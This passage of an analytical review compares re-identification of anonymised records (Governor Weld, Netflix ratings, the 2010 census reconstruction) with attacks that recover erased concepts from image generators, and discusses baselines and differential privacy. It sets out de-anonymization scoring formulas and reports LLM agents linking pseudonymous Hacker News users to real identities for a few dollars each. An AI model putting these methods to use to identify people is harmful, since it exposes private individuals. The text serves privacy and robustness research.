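| Expected score if nothing survives | 1/N for a list of N people | The rate for a never-trained reference, usually unknown |
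| What the attacker supplies | Pictures of other people for training, and clear pictures of the targets for matching | Often pictures of the erased concept |

Similarity and image-quality scores are no better evidence of privacy than of erasure. Todt and colleagues used LPIPS to measure how much of the original picture each method preserved. The methods that add noise changed the pictures most, and they include DP Snow, one of the easiest methods to reverse. The ESD paper treated a large LPIPS distance as evidence that a style had gone. DP Snow would have looked like one of the safest methods if researchers on faces had interpreted the score that way.

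Looking natural doesn't make an anonymised face safe or unsafe either. Todt and colleagues had 450 people rate anonymised pictures and found no general trade-off between naturalness and resistance to reversal. Fawkes scored very high for naturalness and was highly reversible, while DeepPrivacy, which generates a new face, scored above average and was hard to reverse. In Lu and colleagues' comparison of seven erasers, by contrast, the methods that resisted attacks best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. A likely reason is that a program can replace the pixels of a face and leave the rest of the photograph alone, whereas a generator uses the same weights for many subjects.

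Adapting an attack to the protection helps in both fields, sometimes by a similar amount. Recognition of blurred faces rose from below 30% with standard recognisers to above 60% with a retrained one, and Receler's figure rose from 12.4% to 56.0% under embeddings learned on Receler itself. Attackers in both fields can also wait for better tools, because nobody can recall a published photograph or a downloaded model, and its protection stays as it was on the day of release.

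The largest difference is that a test on faces has a known right answer. Each altered picture shows a particular person, and guessing would be right once in N attempts. The attacker's network in Todt and colleagues' study had trained on 4,500 people, none of them among the 300 targets, so it could have learned what faces look like in general but not what any target looks like. The clear photographs of the targets were used only afterwards, for matching. When the recogniser named the right person far more often than chance, the information must have come from the altered picture.

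Attacks on erased models usually can't rule out that the attacker supplied the concept, and without a reference model never trained on that concept, they have no equivalent of 1/N. But erasure researchers could borrow part of the design by testing for details the attacker didn't supply. After erasing a particular church, for example, a tester could learn an embedding from photographs of its front and then prompt the model for its back. A plausible back would prove little, since any model that can generate churches could produce one. If the images matched the real back more often than they did in the same test on churches missing from the training data, the information almost certainly came from the weights.

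## Re-identified records: the governor, the film ratings and the health-data review

Studies of anonymised faces report the share of test subjects that a recogniser could identify. The best-known attacks on tables of personal records each identified only one or two people, and privacy researchers still disagree about what such a small number proves. The same question arises when an attack on an image generator finds a single prompt that recovers an erased concept.

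### Finding the governor

In the 1990s, the agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers the medical records of about 135,000 employees and family members. The records omitted names but included each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. In *k-anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) describes buying the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars. It gave the same three details next to each voter's name. William Weld, then the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his ZIP code. Anyone with both files could therefore look up his diagnoses and medication.

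Sweeney also estimated that these three details could single out 87% of Americans, though a later estimate was 63%. Details that identify someone only in combination are called a quasi-identifier. Her remedy, k-anonymity, requires every combination of these details in a published table to appear at least k times. The k-Same method applies the same idea to faces.

Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, objects that the voter list could not show that Weld's details were unique. It had 54,805 names, but Cambridge had about 99,000 residents. An unregistered man in the same ZIP code might have shared Weld's birth date. If n men of his age lived there, the probability that none of the others did is

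P = (364/365)^(n − 1)

The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code, which gives 62%. With 150 men, the lowest number Barth-Jones thinks likely, the figure is 66%. He concludes that the match had about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats all the other men as possible matches, although the voter list had ruled out the registered ones. By Barth-Jones's figures, about 35% of voting-age residents were missing from the list. If that also held for men of 50, only about 61 other men remained possible matches, and P rises to about 85%, still well short of certainty.

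How much the gap matters depends on where the attacker starts. An attacker who starts with an unknown patient's record and looks for a name needs a complete list of residents, because an incomplete one may omit the patient. An attacker who starts with Weld and knows that his records are in the file needs only his three details. If just one patient in the file matches them, that patient is Weld, even if another resident who isn't registered to vote shares the same details. Narayanan and Felten (2014) make a similar point in *No silver bullet*, writing that Sweeney needed only the governor's details and could have found them elsewhere if he had never registered to vote.

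Barth-Jones accepts that the record was Weld's but attributes the identification to newspaper coverage. After Weld collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, the press reported which hospital he went to, some of his tests and his discharge the next day. Those facts could have identified his record without a voter list, but few patients get such coverage. Weld's age also made him unusually easy to find in a ZIP code full of students. About a thousand men aged 20 lived there, and only about 6% of them would have had a birth date that none of the others shared.

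So Weld's case is a poor guide to the average patient's risk. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Sweeney makes the modest claim that it was the first to show how demographic details could link health data to public information, which one patient is enough to demonstrate.

The risk also depends heavily on which details a table keeps. US health privacy rules that took effect in 2003 include a standard called Safe Harbor. It requires data holders to remove 18 kinds of identifier and to shorten birth dates to the year and most ZIP codes to three digits. Barth-Jones calculates that under this standard Weld would have shared his remaining details with 7,299 other men. Sweeney estimated in 2007 that the remaining details could identify 0.04% of Americans.

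### Eight film ratings

In 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. The data covered about one subscriber in eight and included ratings and their dates, but no names. Netflix told contestants that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, partly because it had released only a sample.

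Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, imagined an attacker who knows roughly how someone rated a few films, and when. For every record in the data, their algorithm adds up a score over those films:

score = Σ wᵢ · (e^(−|ρᵢ − ρ′ᵢ| / 1.5) + e^(−|dᵢ − d′ᵢ| / 30))

ρᵢ and dᵢ are the rating and date the attacker believes are correct for film i, and ρ′ᵢ and d′ᵢ are those in the record. (The paper prints the exponents without the minus and absolute-value signs, but the method needs them.) A perfect match on one film adds 2 before weighting. A rating one star off and a date two weeks off still add 1.14, so the method tolerates small errors.

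The weight wᵢ is 1/log nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film that 100 people rated therefore counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 people rated. Almost everyone has seen the blockbusters, so they help little in identifying whose record it is.

The best score alone doesn't settle the matter, because some record always comes first. The algorithm declares a match only if the winner is well clear of the runner-up:

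(best score − second-best score) / σ ≥ 1.5

where σ is the standard deviation of all the scores. This rule deals with the objection that the right record might not be in the sample. To test it, Narayanan and Shmatikov ran searches twice, once on the full data and once after deleting the target's record. The algorithm usually found the record when it was there and reported no match when it wasn't.

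Erasure research has no control this cheap, since the nearest equivalent is a never-trained reference.

The attacker needed only a few ratings to single out most records. With eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days, the attacker could single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Without any dates, the attacker could single out 84% using six correct ratings out of eight, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated.

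In these experiments, the attacker's knowledge came from the target's own record, with errors added. The percentages therefore apply to an attacker who already knows these things about a subscriber, for instance from talking to a colleague about films. They don't measure how often anyone has this knowledge.

### Two people out of how many?

Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the attack on real people. They took the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, searched for the same people in the Netflix data, and found two matches. In those two cases, the best-matching record was 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the second-best, while for nearly all the other users the gap was at most 2. Nobody confirmed the matches, but gaps of that size are very unlikely to be accidents. Each match exposed films that the person had rated only on Netflix, some of which suggested political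 or religious views.

According to the paper, this result does not show what percentage of IMDb users an attacker could identify. Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF still calculated a percentage in their 2014 defence of de-identification. They divided the two matches by all 480,189 subscribers and got 0.0004%. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Making Perfect De-Identification the Enemy of Good De-Identification* compares that figure to the odds of being struck by lightning. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) lists the same result as 2 of 50, or 4%, which is almost ten thousand times higher.

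The 0.0004% is wrong as a success rate because nobody searched for the other 480,000 subscribers. The 4% is closer, but it counts people whom no attack could have found because they weren't in the data. If all 50 IMDb users had been Netflix subscribers, a one-in-eight sample would have included only about six of them, so finding two would be a success rate of about a third. None of the three figures measures the risk to an ordinary subscriber, because the numbers are so small and so much about the 50 users is unknown.

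### Fourteen attacks that worked

El Emam and colleagues examined whether such attacks show that de-identification has failed in general. They screened about 1,500 articles from before November 2010 and found 14 attacks, six of them on health data. On average, the attacks re-identified 26% of records (95% confidence interval 5% to 48%), and those on health data re-identified 34% (0% to 74%). Both intervals are very wide.

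Five of the health attacks reported how many records were in the data:

| Data attacked | Records re-identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts employees, including Weld | 1 of 135,000 | 0.0007% |
| US data, attacked by researchers (2006) | 79% of 550 | 79% |
| Cancer registry, attacked by an expert witness in a court case | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Canadian data, attacked by a researcher (2009) | 1 of 3,510 | 0.03% |
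| US hospital records prepared under Safe Harbor | 2 of 15,000 | 0.013% |

The 34% is almost exactly the plain average of these five shares, but it isn't close to any of them. Two attacks re-identified most of the records and three re-identified almost none. Pooling all the records gives about 0.3%, which is no better, because Sweeney was looking for one governor and never tried to identify the other 134,999 people.

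Only two of the 14 attacks in the review were on data that had been de-identified to an existing standard. One matched a sample of UK census records with a household survey and confirmed only a few matches. In the other, listed in the last row of the table, the team paid for a commercial database of personal details, and the hospital system checked the proposed matches. El Emam and colleagues' main conclusion is that the remaining twelve attacks show only that improperly de-identified data can be re-identified, and that the evidence is too thin to judge de-identification methods as such.

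The second half of that conclusion is sound. The rate of 2 in 15,000 is better evidence than most of the other results because it has a known denominator and confirmed matches. But it comes from one team using one database. Given chance variation, the true rate for the same attack could be as high as about 0.05%, and the figure sets no upper limit on what a different attacker could do.

The 14 attacks are also a selected sample, partly because the review included only studies that had re-identified at least one person. If researchers attacked 100 tables and succeeded on ten, a review with this rule would include only those ten attacks and show a success rate of 100%.

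Publication also filters out both failed and successful attacks. El Emam and colleagues suggest that editors find failed attacks dull and that few people try to attack well-protected data. They also repeat an anecdote about a banker who looked up borrowers in a cancer registry, and such a person has every reason not to publish. Narayanan and Felten write that most re-identification is too easy to make a paper and that reviewers regularly reject attacks for being too simple. Nobody knows how many failed or successful attacks went unpublished, but El Emam and colleagues calculated that 23 unpublished studies with a success rate of 10% would pull the average significantly below 26%, while 65 with a rate of 30% would push it significantly above.

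A correction from El Emam and colleagues (2015) discloses that El Emam founded a company called Privacy Analytics and that all four authors did paid consulting on de-identification. This doesn't change the counts, but it is relevant because one side of the dispute sells de-identification and the other builds academic careers on breaking it.

### What it means for de-identification to work

Cavoukian and Castro relied on research of this kind. According to *Setting the Record Straight*, ITIF's 2014 summary of their paper, commentators had overstated the findings, and the risk from "properly de-identified data" was much lower than the headlines suggested. Narayanan and Felten replied within weeks that de-identification "still doesn't work". They compared the 0.0004% figure to a video of someone defeating a car's security system, and wrote that it would be a mistake to feel safe because only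 one car in a million had been broken into.

In *De-Identification*, El Emam and Arbuckle reject the comparison between re-identifying records and breaking into a system. They argue that breaking in is deterministic, so a method that opens one car opens every car of that model, whereas re-identification is a matter of probability. Re-identifying one record doesn't show that an attacker could re-identify the rest, just as curing one patient with a drug doesn't show that the drug will cure everyone.

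They are right about the two IMDb users, but Narayanan and Shmatikov didn't rely on those two alone. Their experiments with known ratings covered the data as a whole, and the attack singled out nearly every record. That is much closer to evidence of a general weakness than to one isolated success.

The two sides had already disagreed over a real data release. In 2011, the organisers of the Heritage Health Prize, a contest to predict patients' future health, planned to give contestants insurance records that El Emam's team had de-identified. The team estimated the probability of re-identifying a patient at 0.84%. The organisers also hired Narayanan to attack the data, and he calculated that up to 12.5% of patients could be at risk.

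Both estimates depend on what the attacker is assumed to know. El Emam's team assumed, for example, that an attacker would not know whether a heart attack came before a broken arm. Narayanan and Felten find that baffling, since a friend or neighbour would know. El Emam and Arbuckle reply that the 12.5% figure applies only if the attacker knows seven of a patient's diagnosis codes, which most patients couldn't list themselves. About a quarter of the patients had seven or more codes, and roughly half of those patients were unique.

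Both criticisms seem fair. A fifteenfold difference between two experts' figures for the same table supports Narayanan and Felten's view that such probabilities are fragile. It doesn't support their stronger claim that calculating them is meaningless, because each figure is informative about the attacker assumed. El Emam and Arbuckle also point out that the test didn't identify a single patient. Without a successful identification, it wouldn't have qualified for the 2011 review.

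Much of the disagreement is about what it means for de-identification to "work". In a column summarised by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Barth-Jones asks whether it must guarantee privacy absolutely or whether a dramatic cut in risk is enough, as it is for door locks and seat belts. Re-identifying one person disproves an absolute guarantee, but judging a cut in risk requires a re-identification rate, with a stated attacker and a proper denominator.

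### Data that experts had prepared

Later replies addressed two of the defenders' arguments, that incomplete data leaves every match in doubt and that attackers had targeted badly prepared data.

In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) built a statistical model that learns from a sample how often people's details occur together. It then estimates the probability that a particular match is correct, even if most of the population is missing from the data. So an attacker with an incomplete list can estimate the chance that a match is wrong, and that chance may be very small. By the model's estimate, 15 demographic details would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans correctly, though an attacker would still have to find out those details.

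Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, challenged the claim about bad preparation. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students on their online courses. Experts and lawyers had first prepared the data to meet a US law on student privacy, using k-anonymity with k = 5. A student's record gave only a year of birth and a country or continent, which is coarser than Safe Harbor requires.

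The experts had protected each course's details separately, along with the list of courses a student took, but not the combination of all these details. When Cohen combined them, 33,925 students, or 7.1%, were unique. Many records had gaps that could hide a second match, but 9,125 students were unique even after allowing for those gaps.

Cohen then paid $119.95 for a month's subscription to LinkedIn, where people list their course certificates, and searched for 135 of the most recognisable students. He matched three. Each had also failed to finish a course, which they had presumably not made public. He is 90 to 95% confident in the matches but could not confirm them, because the ethics board did not let him contact anyone.

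The rate of three out of 135 does not measure the risk for all 476,532 students, because Cohen chose the 135 for being easy to recognise, which raises the rate, and could see only part of LinkedIn, which lowers it. The attack refutes the claim that nobody had ever re-identified people in data that experts had prepared under strict rules. El Emam and colleagues did not make that claim, since they counted two such attacks themselves.

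Cohen also describes a theoretical attack that works even if k-anonymity covers every column. For example, a table might list two old people and two young people and record whether each is rich. Neither of the young people is. To make every row appear at least twice, a program hides whether the two old people are rich. If it hides only what it must, a reader can infer that exactly one of them is rich, because if both or neither were, their rows would already have matched and the program would have hidden nothing.

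Cohen proves that, for certain kinds of data, this reasoning recovers a large share of the hidden values from the output of any program that generalises in fixed steps and never hides more than necessary. As far as he knows, none of the free software packages he lists guarantees that it hides no more than necessary. The proof therefore refutes a general claim about k-anonymity but does not show how often real tables are vulnerable.

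### One working prompt and many copies

Under El Emam and Arbuckle's distinction between cars and patients, erased models are like the cars. Finding Weld's record did not help anyone find another patient's, but a prompt that makes an erased model draw churches works on every copy of that model, and whoever finds it can publish it. One attack that works reliably is therefore stronger evidence against an erased model than one identified patient is against a medical table.

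This reasoning applies only to one model and one concept. The objection about single patients holds for other concepts and other erasure methods. For instance, Concept Inversion recovered churches from ESD's model but not from Forget-Me-Not's. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that nobody can undo an edit, or the claim that an attack undoes every edit.

Selection also affects published results on erasure. Researchers have reason to feature the models their attack breaks or the attacks their eraser survives. Pham and colleagues' headline average for objects, for example, rose just because they moved three methods to an appendix. An average over published attacks is therefore no better an estimate of how often erasure fails than the 26% is of how often de-identification fails. A more useful estimate would come from choosing the models, concepts and attacks in advance and reporting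 the result for every combination.

### Identification for a few dollars

Part of the case for de-identification was that attacks were too difficult and expensive. Barth-Jones wrote in 2012 that re-identifying properly prepared health data took time, money and serious mathematical skill. He cited estimates that attacks using voter lists cost from nothing to $17,000 per person, depending on the state.

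Language models have made it much cheaper to identify people from their ordinary writing on the internet. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They had a language model summarise each person's posts and remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no usable answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

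These users were easy to identify because people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder. A smaller, more realistic test used interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent tried 33 of the interviews and offered 11 names, and the researchers judged nine of them correct. As with Netflix, the rate depends on the denominator, since nine is 27% of the interviews tried but 7% of all those published.

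To find out what the language models contributed, Lermen and colleagues also built a version that works in fixed steps. A model extracts facts from the posts, a search finds similar profiles, and another model compares the best candidates and gives a confidence score. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, this version linked 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, while a method adapted from the Netflix attack linked 0.1%. Without the comparison step, the new version linked only 4.4%.

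Every user in this test had a matching profile among the candidates. In real use, many people would have no match, so more of the answers would be wrong.

Lermen and colleagues attribute the threat more to lower cost than to new ability, since a skilled investigator would notice the same clues. But lower cost changes who is at risk, because an investigator who needs hours per person will save them for someone like a governor, while an agent that costs a few dollars can work through a whole forum. People who posted there years ago can't take their words back. In *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) expected released data in general to become more exposed as tools improve and other datasets appear.

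Easier attacks won't raise every low rate, though. The rate of 2 in 15,000 for hospital records may be low because Safe Harbor removed most of the identifying details, and a language model can't match details that are no longer there. A rate that is low only because the search was slow or clumsy, as AdvUnlearn's was before RECORD, is much less reassuring. Xue and colleagues have also tested language-model agents as attackers on concept erasure, so low attack success rates from 2023 may already be out of date.

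## The 2010 US census reconstruction and the test against chance

The Census Bureau attacked its own published tables from the 2010 US census and reported identifying about 52 million people, far more than the attacks on medical records and film ratings had identified. Critics replied that guessing would have done almost as well.

### Rebuilding people from tables

The Census Bureau keeps individual answers confidential and publishes counts, many of them for single census blocks. A block is the smallest area on the census map, and some blocks have only one resident. Every published count rules out some combinations of residents, and enough counts together may leave only one possible combination.

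An imaginary block has three residents, and its published tables give their median age and mean age as 30. The middle resident must be 30. The three ages add up to 90, so the other two add up to 60, and the youngest could be any age from 0 to 30. That leaves 31 solutions. If another table lists one male, aged 55 to 59, he must be the oldest resident, and only five solutions remain. If a further table gives the mean age of the two females as 16, their ages add up to 32, so they must be 2 and 30, and the male must be 58. Together, the tables determine every resident's age and sex, although no list of residents was published.

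In its attack, the Bureau used counts by age, sex, race and ethnicity instead of means, and solved the resulting equations with a commercial solver. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) works through an Alabama block with 16 residents, where exactly one set of 16 records fits the tables.

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved the general theorem behind this in 2003 for a database of n yes-or-no records, as Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) explain in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*. An attacker who can ask a realistic number of counting questions can rebuild nearly all the records if the errors in the answers stay well below √n, which is 1,000 for a million records.

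The 2010 tables contained no deliberate errors of that kind. Instead, the Bureau exchanged some households between areas before making the tables, a method called swapping. It considered the individual records, even after swapping, too sensitive to publish in full, and released only a 10% sample of them, for areas with at least 100,000 people. But it published more than 150 billion statistics calculated from the same records, many of them for individual blocks.

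### Guessing at random

The Census Bureau's chief scientist, John Abowd, described the first version of the attack in court papers in 2021. *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) reports that the Bureau used 6.2 billion statistics to build a record of block, age, sex, race and ethnicity for every resident. 46.48% of these records matched a real person on the same block. The Bureau then searched commercial databases, which contain names, for people with the same block, age and sex. It found a match for 45% of the records and confirmed 38% of those matches in its confidential files, so it counted 17% of the population as re-identified. *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) reports that Abowd called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

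Ruggles and Van Riper objected that the Bureau had not calculated how many matches chance would produce. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex. Then they drew 10,000 new combinations of age and sex and searched for them in the blocks. In 52.6% of cases, somebody matched. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right for 77.8% of people, so a guess at all four characteristics should succeed in about

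0.526 × 0.778 = 40.9%

of cases, which isn't far below 46.48%. The Bureau's own results also suggested chance. Large blocks had three times the match rate of small ones, although reconstruction ought to work best on small blocks. A block of 250 people has about a 76% chance of containing someone of any given age and sex.

Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation somewhat overstated the accuracy of guessing because it could count the same real person more than once. If a block has one woman of 30 and a guesser invents three, their method counts three matches. Abowd and colleagues criticise this and allow each real person to match only once. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, guessing got age and sex right in 2.6% of cases, while the Bureau's reconstructed records matched on all four characteristics in just over 20%.

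The 46.48% is a poor measure of the reconstruction because most block tables give age in groups, often of five years, so the exact age within a group was largely a guess. In the fuller account, 46.6% of the reconstructed records matched the real answers on exact age and everything else, but 91.9% matched when any age in the right group counted as a match.

### Learning about a group and learning about a person

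Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer raised a different objection, that rebuilding a record doesn't identify anyone. Suppose ten 44-year-old men live on a block, and all of them are white and not Hispanic. An attacker with a list of their names can assign the right race to all ten, but only because they all have the same one. If the records also contained each man's relationship to the head of his household, and no two were alike, the attacker would have a one-in-ten chance of matching a given name to the right record.

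They also pointed out that many sets of records can fit the same tables. In response, Abowd and colleagues used the solver to measure how much two such sets could differ. With ages grouped, they couldn't differ at all for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Anyone can repeat this check with the public tables, so an attacker would know which records were certain. But those records were certain only to match the swapped records. In blocks with fewer than ten people, only 74.0% of the swapped records agreed with the real answers, so swapping had given the smallest blocks some protection.

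To deal with the ten similar men, Abowd and colleagues compare what an attacker can infer about someone with what the attacker could have inferred if the tables had left out that person's record. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents reported being white and no other race. A guess that a particular resident is white is very likely to be right, but it would be just as likely to be right if she had never filled in the form, so the census has not disclosed her answer.

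Rerunning the attack with each person left out in turn would take far too much computing, so Abowd and colleagues used two kinds of guess instead. One always picks the block's most common race and ethnicity, and the other picks at random in proportion to how common each combination is on the block. They then looked at an exposed group of people who were the only ones of their sex and age group on the block, differed from its most common race and ethnicity, and lived where only one reconstruction was possible. Without such a person's record, the tables would contain nobody an attacker could link to their name.

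The table gives the share of links where the inferred race and ethnicity were right. "Bureau's data" refers to an attacker who has everyone's exact address, sex and age from the census itself.

| Source of the inference | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, Bureau's data | Exposed group, commercial data | Exposed group, Bureau's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
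| Most common answer on the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Random draw from the block | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

Ruggles and Van Riper were right about the headline figure. With commercial data, guessing the most common answer did slightly better than the attack. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) calls this kind of guess a "simple inference non-attack" because census data are supposed to allow it. But for the exposed group, the attack was right 19 times out of 20, far more often than any guess.

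The random draw, at 20.9%, is a fairer baseline than guessing the most common answer, at 3.3%, because that guess is almost bound to fail for people selected for having a different answer. The 95.4% counts only people whom the commercial data placed on the right block. Only 37% of all the commercial records matched a census record on person, block, sex and age group, and an outsider couldn't easily tell which ones did.

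Abowd and colleagues' abstract describes correct inferences about 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy, but 3.4 million is the size of the whole exposed group. Using the Bureau's own data, the attack linked 2.4 million of them and inferred correctly for 2.3 million. With commercial data, it inferred correctly for 560,000. Those 560,000 are about 1% of the original 52 million, but they are much better evidence that the tables revealed individual answers.

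### Baselines at every level of the map

Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, built the comparison with guessing into a different attack. Their program starts from a made-up set of records and adjusts it until its statistics come close to the published ones. Because the procedure is partly random, each run gives a different result, and the program ranks records by how often they turn up across many runs. The score for the top k records is

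match rate = (number of the k records that occur in the real data) / k

A match rate means little on its own, because anyone can guess common combinations. Dick and colleagues compared the attack's match rate with that of guesses based on records from the whole country, the same state, the same county and so on down to the area under attack. For this hardest baseline, they randomly split the area's records in half, attacked the statistics of one half and used the other half to make the baseline guesses.

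They tested 50 census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people, and 300 blocks, using synthetic records that the Bureau had released. Starting from random records, the attack beat every baseline except the last. Starting from the other half's records, it beat that one too. The additional matches must have come from the published statistics, because the baseline already contained everything else the attacker knew. (The synthetic data made the last baseline unusually strong. Many records occurred exactly five times, and a random split puts at least one copy in each half 93.75% of the time.)

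Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* and found that the top-ranked records were the most common ones. The correlation between a record's rank and its number of copies in the data was between 0.71 and 0.99. One block-level record had about 800 copies, so an attacker who attached a name to it would have roughly a 1-in-800 chance of being right. Unique records, which carry the real risk of identification, didn't stand out in the ranking.

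The two results are compatible. Beating the baseline shows that an attack uses information from the published statistics, but the people whose records it reconstructs correctly may be those whom disclosure would harm least. Keller and Abowd (2023), in *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality*, cite the ranking as a guide for attackers and argue that a partial reconstruction is enough to cause harm. The exposed group in the Bureau's experiment supports that conclusion better than the ranking does.

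### A guarantee instead of a test

Any test covers only the attacks that somebody has tried. For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on what the published figures can reveal. Let M be a procedure that adds random noise to statistics before publication. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible publications,

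Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Suppose an attacker would guess a woman's race correctly 20% of the time if the database contained somebody else's record in place of hers. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can be right at most 20% × e^0.1, or 22.1%, of the time when her real record is there. This holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, because they all have to work from what was published. The definition includes the comparison that Abowd and colleagues had to approximate with guesses.

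The standard way to protect a single count is to add noise with an average size of 1/ε, which makes the count less accurate. With ε = 0.1, the count is off by 10 on average. That error hardly matters for a city, but it makes the count for a block of 12 people useless. The ε values for all the statistics published about the same people add up, so if the total for 1,000 counts has to stay at 0.1, this simple method gives each count an average error of 10,000.

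The Bureau avoided errors on that scale by allowing a much larger total ε. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer report that it rose from 4.5 to 10.2, then to 19.61 in 2021 and 39.907 in 2022. The last two figures use a slightly weaker version of the definition. Since e^39.907 is about 2 × 10¹⁷, an attacker could go from one chance in a quadrillion to near certainty without breaking the guarantee.

A bound this loose describes the worst case, and the Bureau spread the total over a vast number of statistics, so it doesn't mean that the data are exposed. But the guarantee alone can't show that the 2020 tables are safe. The more persuasive evidence comes from another test, in which Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the 2010 answers and ran the same attack with commercial data. The attack's accuracy for the exposed group fell from 95.4% to 21.7%, close to the random draw. Swapping half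 of all households left it at 76.4%. The 2020 method did well against this particular attack, but Abowd and colleagues hadn't redesigned the attack for noisy tables.

Accuracy suffered most in small places. In blocks with fewer than ten people, only 8.0% of the protected records agreed with the real answers, compared with 77.0% in blocks of 1,000 or more. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer cite a newspaper report that the 2020 census counted 14 people living on a Chicago block that consists entirely of a bend in the river. They also argue that the Bureau's comparisons were unfair to swapping, because the 2010 census had kept exact population totals for more than six million blocks, while the new method kept them only for states.

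Whether the protection is worth this depends partly on whether anyone would carry out the attack. *It's None of Their Damn Business* points out that there is no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers from the decennial census. Keller and Abowd reply that an organisation that finds a security flaw in its software shouldn't wait for a hacker to exploit it before fixing it.

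### A concept has no list of records

Differential privacy compares data with and without one record, so it requires a clear definition of a record. An erased concept has no such definition. Garbage trucks, for example, appear in training pictures with captions about streets, strikes or holidays, and nobody has a complete list of those pictures.

Even a perfect list wouldn't help much, because differential privacy is designed to hide what is particular to one record while preserving what many records have in common. Thousands of pictures share the look of a garbage truck, much as most residents of Lincoln County share the trait of being white. The definition also covers groups, but ε grows with the size of the group. If 1,000 pictures show garbage trucks, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one picture becomes ε = 100 for all of them, which lets probabilities change by a factor of e^100 and so provides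 no useful limit. For a private person who appears in three photographs, ε would be 0.3, which is still a meaningful limit.

Concept erasure could borrow the form of the definition, though. A guarantee might require that, for every attack A allowed by a stated threat model,

Pr[A succeeds on the erased model] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A succeeds on the reference] + δ

where the reference is a model trained without the concept and δ is a small allowance for failure. An erased model that relearns churches only as fast as the reference learns them doesn't violate this guarantee.

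A developer could meet this condition with ε = 0 by training a new model without the concept, but that requires the missing list and the expense that erasure was meant to avoid. None of the editing methods tested so far has such a proof, and SCORE's proof is much narrower.

### What an attack would find anyway

Researchers can still measure both sides of the inequality for the attacks they have. The experiments on erased models measure only the left side, apart from a few controls such as Pham and colleagues' digit model. A recovery rate reported without the right side is open to the same objection as the Bureau's 46.48%.

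The census results also show why comparing only averages is a mistake. Over the whole population, the attack looked no better than guessing, because most people resemble their neighbours. An average over ten erased objects could mislead in the same way. An attack might "recover" churches from either model because their parts are so common, while a cartoon character with an unusual face would be much harder to assemble. The most informative concepts are those the attack rarely produces from the reference model, and researchers should choose them before attacking the erased model.

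Dick and colleagues' random split could also strengthen the less demanding kind of test that uses invented objects. Researchers could invent twenty objects, choose ten at random and add pictures of those ten to a generator's training data. They would then erase all twenty by name and run the same attack on each, with the same number of example pictures. The ten untrained objects would show how often the attack produces an object that the same edited model never learned. If erasure had removed everything the generator learned about the trained objects, they would be no easier to recover than the others. The chance that they had the ten highest recovery rates would then be 1 in 184,756, the number of ways to choose ten objects from twenty. The random choice matters because researchers who picked the ten themselves might put the objects that are easier to recover in one group.

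## How strong an attacker the law assumes

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn, including one who already knows everyone else's answers. Privacy law mostly requires less protection. European legislators and regulators let an organisation treat records as anonymous if the records can withstand an attacker who makes a serious effort with realistic means. This standard falls somewhere between the two sides of the 2014 exchange on de-identification.

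### "Reasonably likely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, meaning information about a person whom someone can identify. If nobody can identify the people in a table, its owner can publish it without regard to the GDPR. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, the owner has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by the owner or by anybody else. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as the cost, the time needed, the technology available and how that technology is developing.

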